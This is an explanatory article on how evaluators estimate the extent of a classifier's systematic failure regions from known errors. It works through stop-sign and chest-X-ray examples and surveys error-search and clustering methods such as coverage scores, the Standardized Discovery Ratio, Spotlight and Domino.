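# Estimating the Extent of a Classifier's Systematic Failures from the Errors Found So Far

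## From a few errors to a failure region

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photo "stop sign" or "speed limit", or an X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Its errors are often systematic, meaning that they belong to a group of related inputs on which it fails far more often than elsewhere. The evaluator, who checks the classifier, usually has only a few such errors and has to infer from them how far the group extends. A repair based on too small a group leaves most of the failures in place, while too large an estimate leads people to stop using the classifier on inputs it handles well.

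### How an evaluator measures a classifier

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct class. The evaluator keeps some of these examples out of training to form the test set. Accuracy is the fraction of test-set predictions that are correct. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, an accuracy of 80%; the error rate is then 20%. Labels beyond the test set cost money because somebody has to identify the correct class of each new input. A person or procedure that supplies correct labels at a cost is called an oracle.

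A classifier normally gives a probability for every class along with its prediction. The usual confidence score is the highest of these probabilities, which is how *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) defines it. A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction whose score is above some threshold, say 0.9. An older name for these errors is "unknown unknowns", as in the title of *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018). They are the hard ones to deal with in practice, because many systems accept confident predictions automatically and hold back only the doubtful ones.

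An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, computed so that similar inputs get similar lists. A neural network produces an embedding on the way to its answer. In ViT-B/16, one of the image models that Shin and Kim study, the embedding has 768 numbers. The confidence score reduces these to a single number, so two photos can have the same confidence and quite different embeddings. Shin and Kim show that small changes to an embedding affect the score, to a first approximation, along only one of 768 independent directions. Confidence alone is therefore a poor guide to which errors belong together, and many methods for grouping errors use embeddings instead.

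### Why a good average can hide a bad group

Take an invented case. An evaluator runs a traffic-sign classifier on 10,000 photos of stop signs, and it misses 500 of them.

| Photos | Number | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow on the sign | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| No snow on the sign | 9,700 | 320 | 3.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The classifier is 95% accurate overall, but snowy signs make up 3% of the photos and 36% of the misses. The overall error rate is a weighted average, 0.03 × 60% for snowy signs plus 0.97 × 3.3% for the rest, and the small weight on snowy signs obscures their high error rate. Even if the classifier missed every snowy sign, its accuracy would drop only to 93.8%.

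The evaluator does not have this table, because nobody has tagged the photos for snow. Suppose the evaluator goes through the misses one at a time, and the first 20 all come from the 80 photos that show snowy signs at night, perhaps because the recordings of a few night drives happened to come first. The evaluator has discovered a real problem, but cannot tell from these 20 errors whether it is with snow at night, snow in general, night in general, or winter.

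### The chest-drain case

Chest X-rays provide a very similar example. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. It is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied an existing neural network for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's wrong predictions and found that cases without a drain were strikingly common among the collapsed lungs it had missed. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

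The researchers compared the two groups using the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The harder cases, those without a drain, mattered more because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

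The likely explanation is that the network had partly learned to detect the treatment. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) support this with their own classifiers. On two datasets, the classifiers' confidence that there was a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was higher when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had one. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test on CheXNet, a well-known network for the same task, using 6,258 X-rays from outside its training data. When they compared lungs that had a pneumothorax but no drain with lungs that had a drain but no pneumothorax, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59, close to guessing, and it was low even for the largest pneumothoraces. When they compared lungs that had both with lungs that had neither, the AUC was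 between 0.80 and 0.88.

Newer models still have this problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large image models on small pneumothoraces, training only a final layer on top of each. The best model found 96.7% of the cases when a chest tube was visible, but none did better than guessing when there was no tube. Retraining the whole model raised the best result on cases without a tube to 72%. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately trained a network on data in which chest tubes and disease mostly appeared together. On test images that showed only one of the two, its AUC was 0.23, so it usually ranked patients without the disease above patients with it.

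The gap varies from model to model. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured a small gap between the AUC with drains (0.840) and without (0.812). They also inspected five of their images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain", so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the labels. The disease labels are imperfect too, because those in ChestX-ray14 come from radiology reports and nobody verified them image by image, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026).

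### Region, slice and extent

A failure region is the full set of related inputs on which a classifier's error rate is raised, including inputs that are in no dataset. For the stop-sign classifier, it includes the snowy signs that cars will pass next winter. Some papers call a failure region a blind spot. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses that term more narrowly, for a set of images within a dataset that share a concept people can understand and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest.

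A slice is a subset of a dataset, picked out by a method or a description, that someone proposes as the visible part of a failure region. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a classifier and labelled data and returns slices with many errors. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that the classifier should do badly on a slice and that the slice should be coherent, meaning that its members share one property a person can name. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" meets both criteria.

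The extent of a failure region is the set of inputs it includes and the share of expected inputs they make up. The definition of a failure region doesn't settle its extent. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) compare the error rates of examples in one class that have an attribute and those that lack it. If the first rate is much higher, the attribute marks a systematic failure. In their experiments, "much higher" meant a gap of at least ten percentage points in accuracy, the same margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues set. Snow on the sign meets this threshold, with a gap of 57 points.

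Winter might also qualify. Suppose the 300 snowy photos are half of a set of 600 winter photos, and the other half are no harder than average. The classifier then misses about 190 of the 600, or 32%, against 3.3% in the rest of the year. Winter clears the ten-point margin even though only its snowy photos are unusually hard. Snow at night, on the other hand, is too narrow. Even if the classifier missed all 80 snowy night photos, at least 100 of its 180 misses on snowy photos would be among the 220 taken in daytime, an error rate of 45% or more. Snow is the better answer because the error rate is high in snowy photos both day and night, and ordinary in the rest. But the evaluator can check this only after considering snow as a candidate and tagging the photos for it.

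### Four quantities to keep apart

An evaluator who asks how big the problem is may be asking about any of four things.

One question is membership, meaning which inputs belong to the failure region. In the stop-sign case, the rule "snow on the sign" defines membership, even for photos that nobody has taken yet.

The extent of the failure also depends on the share of expected inputs that fall in the region. That share is 3% if the test set resembles the inputs the classifier will meet. Where snow covers 40% of the signs, the same classifier with the same failure region would miss about 26% of all stop signs. The share can be hard to determine even when the membership rule is clear. For collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the test cases. The figure works out to 63% in the test set that Pedersen and colleagues describe, and the sample that Olesen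 and colleagues used had drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. Depending on whose labels are right, the region without drains holds anywhere from a fifth to more than half of the collapsed lungs. The three groups did not label exactly the same images, which may account for part of the spread, but Olesen and colleagues still treat the disagreement as a reason for caution.

The error rate inside the region, 60% for snowy signs, is a separate quantity. The evaluator cannot estimate it from the known errors without also knowing how many similar photos the classifier got right.

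The last quantity to estimate is the share of the region that the known errors represent. The 20 known misses all show snowy signs at night, so they represent 80 of the 300 snowy photos, or 27%. This differs from the share of the region's errors already found, which is 20 out of 180, or 11%. If the 20 misses had come from snowy signs at all hours, they would still be 11% of the errors but could have represented the whole region. How the known errors are spread can therefore matter more than how many there are. Bansal and Weld criticize earlier methods for giving the same credit to five errors clustered in one corner of a blind spot as to five spread across it.

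### Precision and recall of a slice

Two ratios compare a proposed slice with the true failure region. Plumb and colleagues define them by counting images:

precision = (images in both the slice and the region) / (images in the slice)

recall = (images in both the slice and the region) / (images in the region)

Precision and recall always describe a slice here, not a classifier's predictions as they do in other settings. Suppose the evaluator proposes the 80 photos of snowy signs at night as a slice. All 80 lie inside the failure region, so the precision is 80/80, or 100%. The region has 300 photos in the dataset, so the recall is 80/300, or 27%. A slice made of the whole test set would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 3%.

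High precision with low recall is the more deceptive combination, because nothing in the slice looks wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a method that returns "zebras with people" when the classifier fails on all zebras. Each image is a real instance of the problem, but the conclusion is too narrow. They do allow slices to be combined, so if the method also returns "zebras without people", a user can conclude that the problem is zebras in general. Similarly, a second slice of the 220 snowy signs in daylight would raise the evaluator's recall to 100%.

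Outside of experiments, nobody can compute the recall directly, because the true region is unknown. There are five views of what should determine the region's extent instead. The first is nearness to known errors, as in Bansal and Weld, who treat each error as evidence about the inputs most similar to it. The second is clustering, in which the region is a patch of a learned embedding where errors are dense, as in Domino. The third is a shared description, such as "snow on the sign", which addresses the complaint of Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, that patches of an embedding often match no concept a person would recognise. The fourth is a boundary that the evaluator finds by testing further inputs until the failures stop. The fifth is an estimate of the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

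## Errors as evidence about their neighbours

If a classifier misses one snowy stop sign, it will probably miss others that look much like it. On the nearness view, each known error is therefore evidence about similar inputs, and the failure region extends roughly as far as the similarity does. The view grew out of the practical problem of finding high-confidence errors when every oracle check costs money.

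### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied a classifier that detects web pages containing hate speech so that companies can keep their advertisements off them. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, an evaluator has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Checking the least confident predictions finds errors faster, but most of them were already predictable from the low confidence scores.

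The researchers instead paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. In early versions, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, and many sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than missed hate speech. In the final version, the researchers made finding missed hate speech a separate task and paid more for errors the classifier made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents each.

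Of the pages workers submitted, 27% were errors, compared with 9% in a conventional check that sampled evenly from all confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors the workers found.

To test whether the workers' errors were unrelated oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on them to tell missed pages from wrongly flagged ones. It did well on held-out examples, so the errors had regularities that a model could learn. But it did poorly on the errors from the conventional check, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' errors, so the two searches had found different kinds of failure. The errors we know about therefore depend on how people looked for them, and their neighbourhood may be only the part of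 the problem that one search reached.

### One point per error

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for finding a classifier's confident errors. Its example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on photos of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in those photos, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat. White dogs are close together in the data, so finding one should help to find the rest.

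This reasoning assumes, as the paper states, that high-confidence errors cluster and that the features available to the evaluator are informative enough to identify the clusters. If the features are uninformative, no search can do better than a random one.

The algorithm starts with a pool of inputs that the classifier assigned to one class of interest with a confidence above 0.65. It divides the pool into groups of inputs with similar features and confidence. It then treats the choice of which group to check as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. After checking one input from each group, the algorithm repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of its average score so far and an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with few checks. Each error scores one point, minus a deduction for the labelling. In the pet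 photos, the algorithm checked a group of white chihuahuas often at the start and stopped only when it had checked every photo in the group.

To test for clumping, Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread over the groups. Entropy is lower when a few groups hold most of the errors, and it was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. This supports the first assumption, but the researchers introduced some of the clumping themselves, because for three of their four datasets they created the errors by removing particular kinds of example from the training data.

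### Scoring coverage instead of counting errors

Scoring one point per error is a poor way to measure how far a classifier's failures extend, though it suits someone who wants a long list of errors. Bansal and Weld object that it gives clustered errors the same credit as spread-out ones, a near-copy of a known error the same credit as an error from a region nobody knew about, and an error on a freak input the same credit as one in a crowded part of the data, where the classifier will fail often.

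The bandit makes the problem worse, because once it finds errors in a group, it keeps searching there. Bansal and Weld ran an ideal version of it on a classifier trained without any photos of black cats. Most of the first five errors it found were very similar photos of mackerel tabbies near a cage.

Their alternative is a score for how well the known errors cover the pool:

coverage score = sum over every input in the pool of (confidence × similarity to the nearest error found)

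The similarity between two inputs is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between them and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. It runs from 0 to 1. The score is zero until the search finds an error.

In an example pool of ten inputs, each with a confidence of 0.9, six are in region A and four are in region B. Similarity is 0.8 between two inputs in the same region, 0 between inputs in different regions, and 1 between an input and itself. The first error found in A covers itself fully and its five neighbours at 0.8, so it scores 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 4.5. A second error in A raises only its own coverage, from 0.8 to 1, which adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The first error in B adds 0.9 × (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 3.06.

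| Errors found | One point per error | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| One in A | 1 | 4.50 |
| Two in A | 2 | 4.68 |
| All six in A | 6 | 5.40 |
| One in A and one in B | 2 | 7.56 |

Two errors in different regions now count for more than six in the same region. The example also shows diminishing returns, since an error never adds more to a collection than it would have added to just part of that collection. This is because a new error adds evidence about an input only if it is closer to that input than every earlier error, and the distance to the nearest error never increases as the collection grows.

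Choosing the best set of inputs to check is computationally intractable, even if the location of every error is known. But because returns diminish, a greedy procedure, which always takes the error that adds most to the total, is guaranteed by a standard result to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total.

A real evaluator does not know where the errors are. The greedy search therefore multiplies the coverage an input would add if it were an error by the estimated probability that it is one, and checks the input with the highest product. Bansal and Weld divide the pool into clusters and update the probability for a whole cluster after each check:

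new probability = (λ × initial probability + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + inputs checked in the cluster)

The setting λ determines how much weight the initial probability keeps. Suppose λ is 4 and the initial probability is 10%. If three of the first four inputs checked in a cluster are errors, the probability rises to (0.4 + 3) / 8, or 42.5%. If none of them is, it falls to 5%.

Bansal and Weld tested the search on four datasets, taking the initial probabilities from the classifier's confidence. They compared it with the bandit and with a greedy search that was given the location of every error.

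| Dataset | Task | Gain over the bandit | Share of the omniscient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang04 | Subjective or objective sentences about films | 24% | 63% |
| Pang05 | Positive or negative film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| McAuley15 | Positive or negative book reviews, after training on electronics reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Kaggle13 | Cats or dogs, after training without black cats | 46% | 48% |

The last column averages 60.9%, which is the share of the omniscient score that the search reached. The paper describes this as "within 60.9%" of an omniscient upper bound, but the figure is the share reached, not the shortfall. The bound comes from a greedy search, which may not find the best possible set, so in the worst case the true share would be just under 40%. None of these figures measures the share of errors found or the share of a failure region recovered.

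### Coverage without failure

The coverage score measures how close the pool lies to known errors, and an input can be close to an error without being one. In the example, suppose the evaluator checks all six inputs in region A. The score is 4.5 if one is an error and the other five are predicted correctly, and 5.4 if all six are errors. Error rates of 17% and 100% give fairly similar scores because the five correct predictions count as explained and nothing is subtracted for them. Correct predictions do lower the estimated probability of further errors in the cluster, so they affect where the search goes next, but they never shrink the area that the known errors cover.

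This is a serious gap when estimating the extent of a failure region. Suppose the evaluator of the stop-sign classifier has found misses among snowy signs at night. Night photos without snow may resemble these as closely as snowy daytime photos do. The score then gives both groups equal credit, although snow, not darkness, raises the error rate. Bansal and Weld acknowledge in their conclusion that correct predictions may help define the boundary of a blind spot, and leave this for later work.

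How far each error counts as evidence about its neighbours is also an assumption, set by σ. Doubling σ in the example raises the similarity within a region from 0.8 to 0.89 and the score of the first error in A from 4.5 to 4.9, with no new evidence about the classifier. The distances between inputs can also be misleading. Bansal and Weld computed them from raw pixels for the pet photos, so two photos of the same cat could count as distant if the cat was a little further to the left in one of them. This may partly explain why the pet photos had the lowest share in the table.

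Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a more basic problem with the greedy search. On all four of the same datasets, it achieved a lower coverage score than checking the least certain predictions in order, even though it was designed to maximise that score. They repeated each search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs, with 100 checks each time.

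Their explanation is that the formula weights each input in the pool by its confidence, while the error's own confidence hardly matters. If the first error in region A had a confidence of 0.66 and its neighbours stayed at 0.9, that error would score 4.26, nearly as much as the 4.5 for an error at 0.9. Errors are easier to find at low confidence, so a search that stays there finds more errors and accumulates more coverage.

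The simple strategy probably did not win by checking predictions below the original confidence threshold, where errors are plentiful but do not count as high-confidence. If it had, this objection would be weak. Maurer and Bennette describe their least-certain search as starting just above 0.65, the threshold Lakkaraju and colleagues used, although they say this about a later experiment in the same paper. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) explicitly limited the pool to predictions above 65%, and the low-confidence search again did well on the coverage score.

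The finding conflicts with Bansal and Weld, whose greedy search beat the least-certain strategy on all four datasets. The two studies used different pools and budgets, and a different classifier for the pet photos. Still, the later result is unlikely to be due to a lucky sample, since it comes from 1,000 repetitions. A high coverage score is at best weak evidence that a search has mapped the classifier's confident failures.

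### Found errors against expected errors

Errors above a confidence threshold of 0.65 may not be surprising. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, 35% of its predictions at 0.65 are wrong, so finding errors at that rate shows only that the confidence is accurate. Maurer and Bennette argue that an evaluator should instead look for overconfidence, meaning places where errors are more common than the confidence implies.

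They propose a score based on the facility-location problem, in which a company decides where to build depots so that no customer is too far from one. Here the found errors are the depots and the inputs in the pool are the customers:

facility-location score = sum over found errors of log(1 / (1 − confidence)) − average distance from each pool input to the nearest found error

The first term is larger for more confident errors. With natural logarithms, an error adds 1.1 at a confidence of 0.66, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The term reflects how many predictions an evaluator would expect to check to find one error, about 10 at 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. Subtracting the average distance helps spread the search out.

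The new score corrects the bias towards uncertain predictions, but it still measures distance to every input in the pool, including those the classifier gets right. As with the coverage score, a correct prediction changes the estimated chance of error elsewhere but not the score for the errors already found.

Different searches maximise different scores, so Maurer and Bennette needed a neutral way to compare them. They adapted a statistic that medical researchers use to compare observed with expected deaths, and called it the Standardized Discovery Ratio (SDR):

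SDR = errors found / sum over checked inputs of (1 − confidence)

An evaluator who checks 50 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, should expect 5 errors. Finding 10 gives an SDR of 2, and finding 5 gives 1. On Pang04 and Pang05, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, all four searches that the researchers compared had similar SDRs. On the other two datasets, the classifiers were overconfident at higher confidence levels, and the facility-location search usually did best. Its median SDR on the pet photos was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

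Bennette and colleagues applied the ratio to three image datasets, after adjusting each classifier so that its confidence matched its accuracy on separate validation data. On two of the datasets, the bandit and the coverage search had ratios close to 1, meaning they found errors about as often as the confidence scores predicted, so what they learned from known errors gave them little advantage. On the third dataset their ratios were close to 2, but so was the ratio for random checking. The researchers had turned the test photos grey, which made the classifier overconfident in general.

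This is evidence against nearness as these two methods use it. If known errors were good evidence about their neighbours, a search that used them should find errors faster than expected from confidence alone. The methods may have measured nearness badly, since the distances again came from pixels.

The search that Bennette and colleagues propose instead alters each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer, then checks the images that needed less alteration than is usual for images classified with the same confidence. On the pet photos, it found four times the expected number of errors after 20 checks and more than twice the expected number after 50. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur, or on a light background, that the classifier had labelled as cats, which fits a training set without black cats.

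In the same experiment, all the methods, including the bandit, had a similar "spread", and Bennette and colleagues conclude that the searches were probably not getting stuck in one area with many errors. But they calculated the spread from all the inputs that a search checked, not just the errors, so a search could have a high spread even if the errors it found were tightly packed.

The SDR is also a limited guide to extent, because it compares the rate of errors with the rate that the confidence scores imply and does not identify which inputs belong together. Forty scattered errors can give the same ratio as forty errors in one cluster. Bennette and colleagues point out that a value above 1 does not prove that the classifier is overconfident, because the search did not sample its inputs at random.

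### Letting correct predictions limit the region

In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) connect two inputs when each is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, then delete every input that the classifier gets right. They define a failure pattern as a connected group of at least M errors in what remains, and they set M to 10. Two errors that aren't close to each other can still belong to the same pattern if a chain of errors links them, and the pattern ends where correct predictions break every chain.

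Labels are scarce, so the search estimates, for each unlabelled input, the chance that it belongs to a pattern not yet found. An error raises the estimate for similar inputs, and a correct prediction lowers it. Once the search has confirmed a pattern, it treats the errors in that pattern as correct predictions, so that later checks go elsewhere. It selects inputs for labelling in batches of 25, and a setting controls the balance between choosing likely errors and choosing inputs that differ from one another.

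The tests used 15 datasets of about 6,000 images each, adapted from the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino.

| Search | Share of images labelled before the first pattern appeared | Patterns found after labelling 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Guided only by the estimated chance of failure | 11% | 33% |
| Guided only by variety | 36% | 7% |
| Random | 33% | 6% |

These results are better evidence for the nearness view than the SDR results. A search that used known errors and correct predictions to judge their neighbours found about five times as many patterns as random checking. Searching for variety alone was no better than random checking. The embeddings came from the classifiers, so the distances were more meaningful than distances between pixels. However, the "true" patterns in the test were by definition groups of neighbouring errors, which favours a method that looks for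 neighbouring errors.

Under this definition, the size of a pattern also depends on k, which the user chooses. A small k connects few inputs, so most errors stand alone, while a large enough k merges every error in the dataset into a single pattern. Nguyen and Nguyen used values of k from 7 to 24 to make some datasets harder than others, and the share of errors that belonged to any pattern ranged from about 13% to 79%. They also chose the threshold of ten errors without deriving it from a statistical test of whether a sample suffices. Because the search moves on after confirming a pattern, it uses few labels to measure how far the pattern extends.

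A later paper, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), makes the same compromise between following up known failures and looking for new ones. It covers systems that move through a series of states, where testing the real target takes many more resources than testing a substitute. The method chooses scenarios that are likely to fail and that also add information about different operating conditions.

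A more direct way to estimate the extent of a systematic failure is to ask an annotator which errors belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. An annotator looks at another wrong answer, about whether Paris is north or south of Ulaanbaatar, and decides whether it is the same kind of mistake. An algorithm learns from these judgements which other examples belong to the same group.

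The researchers tested this on groups of online comments that people had already marked. For comments tagged "disagree", the best model classified membership with 85.8% accuracy when given 250 of the 12,504 labels. Groups with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. A simpler model hardly improved on the "disagree" and "sad" groups with fewer than 1,000 labels. Nearness is evidently a better guide to membership when a group's comments share words than when they share only an attitude.

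Asking about the examples whose membership was least certain also worked better than asking about a varied selection. The advice to spread checks widely helps with finding new regions, but the task here was to settle where a known region ends. The 85.8% accuracy does not measure how much of the group the model recovered, because accuracy also counts the comments it correctly left out.

### Whether confident errors lie close together

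All of these methods depend on errors lying near other errors. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, object that many confident errors may be thinly scattered, so a search that concentrates on the most promising groups would miss them. They prefer to examine every confident prediction. Their method compares two kinds of resemblance between images, one based on the classifier's features and the other on descriptions written by people. It flags an image when its nearest images by the classifier's features match it less well than its nearest images by the descriptions. They want to catch errors such as an aeroplane that the classifier calls a bird with a confidence of 0.999 because its training data contained no aeroplanes.

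Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, tested directly whether high-confidence errors are concentrated, using seven tabular datasets and a confidence threshold of 0.9. Their method ranks predictions by how suspicious they are, based on confidence, closeness to the training data, agreement among neighbours, and how much the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. They measured the share of high-confidence errors that fell in the top 20% of this ranking, compared with the roughly 20% expected from a random ranking.

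| Dataset | Best earlier method | FALCON-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11% | 73% |
| Bank Marketing | 21% | 74% |
| MiniBooNE | 31% | 67% |
| Magic Telescope | 8% | 22% |
| Nomao | 65% | 73% |
| Spambase | 47% | 44% |
| Phoneme | 51% | 33% |

On the first three datasets the errors were highly concentrated. On Magic Telescope the ranking was barely better than chance, and Phoneme had too few high-confidence errors for a reliable result.

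Even the strong results are weaker evidence for nearness than they seem. On those three datasets, Cenacchi and colleagues also ran the method with only some of its signals. It put 33% of the errors in the top fifth using only closeness to the training data and agreement among neighbours, and 80% using only the certainty signals, compared with 72% for the full method. The certainty signals are all calculated from the confidence score alone. So most of the concentration was along the confidence scale, presumably just above the threshold, and an evaluator could find it without knowing which inputs resemble each other.

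A count of clusters can mislead in a similar way, because a larger collection of errors will often split into more clusters even if the underlying kinds of failure are the same. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures in language models, found more clusters in models with higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.864. The paper takes this as a sign that the number of clusters reflects how varied the failures are, but the correlation could also arise because those models produced more errors to cluster.

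How much a search misses depends on how large the clusters of errors are, as well as on whether errors cluster at all. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026) deals with classifiers for images that record many wavelengths of light at each point on the ground. With a budget of 15 inspection sites, the best-targeted search of the HongHu scene had a precision of 80%, so the inspected areas were mostly true errors. But they contained only 4% of all the errors in the scene, because the errors formed many small clusters spread over a large area.

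## Failure regions as clusters in a learned representation

The searches in the previous section work outwards from individual errors. Clustering methods instead start from a whole labelled dataset and look for regions of an embedding where the classifier's average error is high. They rely on the tendency of trained networks to give similar inputs similar embeddings. If that holds, the inputs in a region with many errors probably have something in common, which nobody needs to have thought of beforehand. Correct predictions lower a region's average error, so a region does not qualify just because it is close to a few errors.

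In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) applied their algorithm to 20,000 Amazon reviews that a classifier had sorted into positive and negative. The first group the algorithm returned consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently marked as negative. The classifier had learned only from English sentences, and the algorithm had no information about the reviews' language.

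The researchers also ranked the reviews by loss, a number that is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct answer a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Almost all the reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label. One read "One star is too high" but had a rating of four or five stars. By looking for patches of high loss, the researchers therefore found a real failure that they would have missed with a list of the worst errors.

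An embedding is not guaranteed to place similar inputs together. d'Eon and colleagues call this tendency an emergent property and say that nobody understands how much it depends on the network's design and training. In their example, a classifier has learned to tell land birds from water birds by the background. Its embedding would mostly represent backgrounds, so a patch of errors would not separate one type of bird from the other.

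### Spotlight: a patch with a minimum size

Spotlight looks for one patch at a time. It gives each input a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = max(1 − τ × squared distance from the centre, 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 further out, and τ controls how quickly it falls. The algorithm searches for the centre and τ that give the highest weighted average loss, subject to the weights adding up to at least S. It starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset, then moves and narrows it in 5,000 small steps. A penalty keeps the total weight from dropping below S.

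To see why the minimum matters, suppose five photos lie in a row, one unit apart, with losses of 0.1, 2, 3, 2 and 0.1. The spotlight is centred on the middle photo.

| τ | Photos with any weight | Total weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1/9 | 5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Without a minimum, the best spotlight would contain only the photo with the highest loss, since an average can't exceed its largest value. A minimum of 2.5 forces the spotlight to include the neighbours, and a minimum of 3.9 forces it to include two photos that the classifier handles well. The evaluator therefore chooses the size of the slice, and the algorithm finds where a slice of that size has the highest average loss.

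d'Eon and colleagues tried several sizes on a classifier that predicts gender from photos of faces. The average loss was 1.51 for a spotlight of 0.1% of the dataset, 0.91 for 0.5%, 0.70 for 2% and 0.56 for 10%. The smallest group was hard to describe and the largest included too many easy photos, but nothing in these figures marks the edge of a failure region. The researchers settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data, after looking at the results. They say that the size cannot be set automatically, because nobody can calculate whether a group of inputs is meaningful.

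In one test, however, they did choose the spotlight's size by a rule. They randomised the labels of 50 related images in a set of 3,000, tried spotlights of 10 to 100 images, and kept the one that best predicted which images the classifier got wrong. That spotlight contained most of the 50 and relatively few other images. The rule can be applied without knowing the true region, but the test included only one planted region.

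To look for more patches, Spotlight reduces the loss of each input in proportion to its weight in the patch just found, then runs again. In the same test, the later spotlights tended to overlap the earlier ones and added few new images, so five spotlights may not correspond to five separate failure regions.

### Domino: clusters that take account of errors

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, searches for all the slices at once. It embeds the images with CLIP, a separate network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as drawn from several clusters, each with its own centre and its own spread in every dimension.

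An ordinary mixture model would group images by appearance and ignore the errors. Adding the loss as one more dimension often fails too, probably because the many other dimensions drown it out. Domino instead records, for each cluster, how often each correct label occurs and how often the classifier gives each answer. The fit between an input and a cluster is then:

fit = P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(correct label | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)]^γ

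Here P(cluster) is the share of the data in the cluster, and the vertical bar means "given". The fitting procedure divides each input among the clusters in proportion to how well it fits each one, recalculates the clusters from their new members, and repeats. Domino fits 25 clusters to the whole dataset, including the parts where the classifier does well, and returns the clusters where the classifier's predictions differ most from the correct labels.

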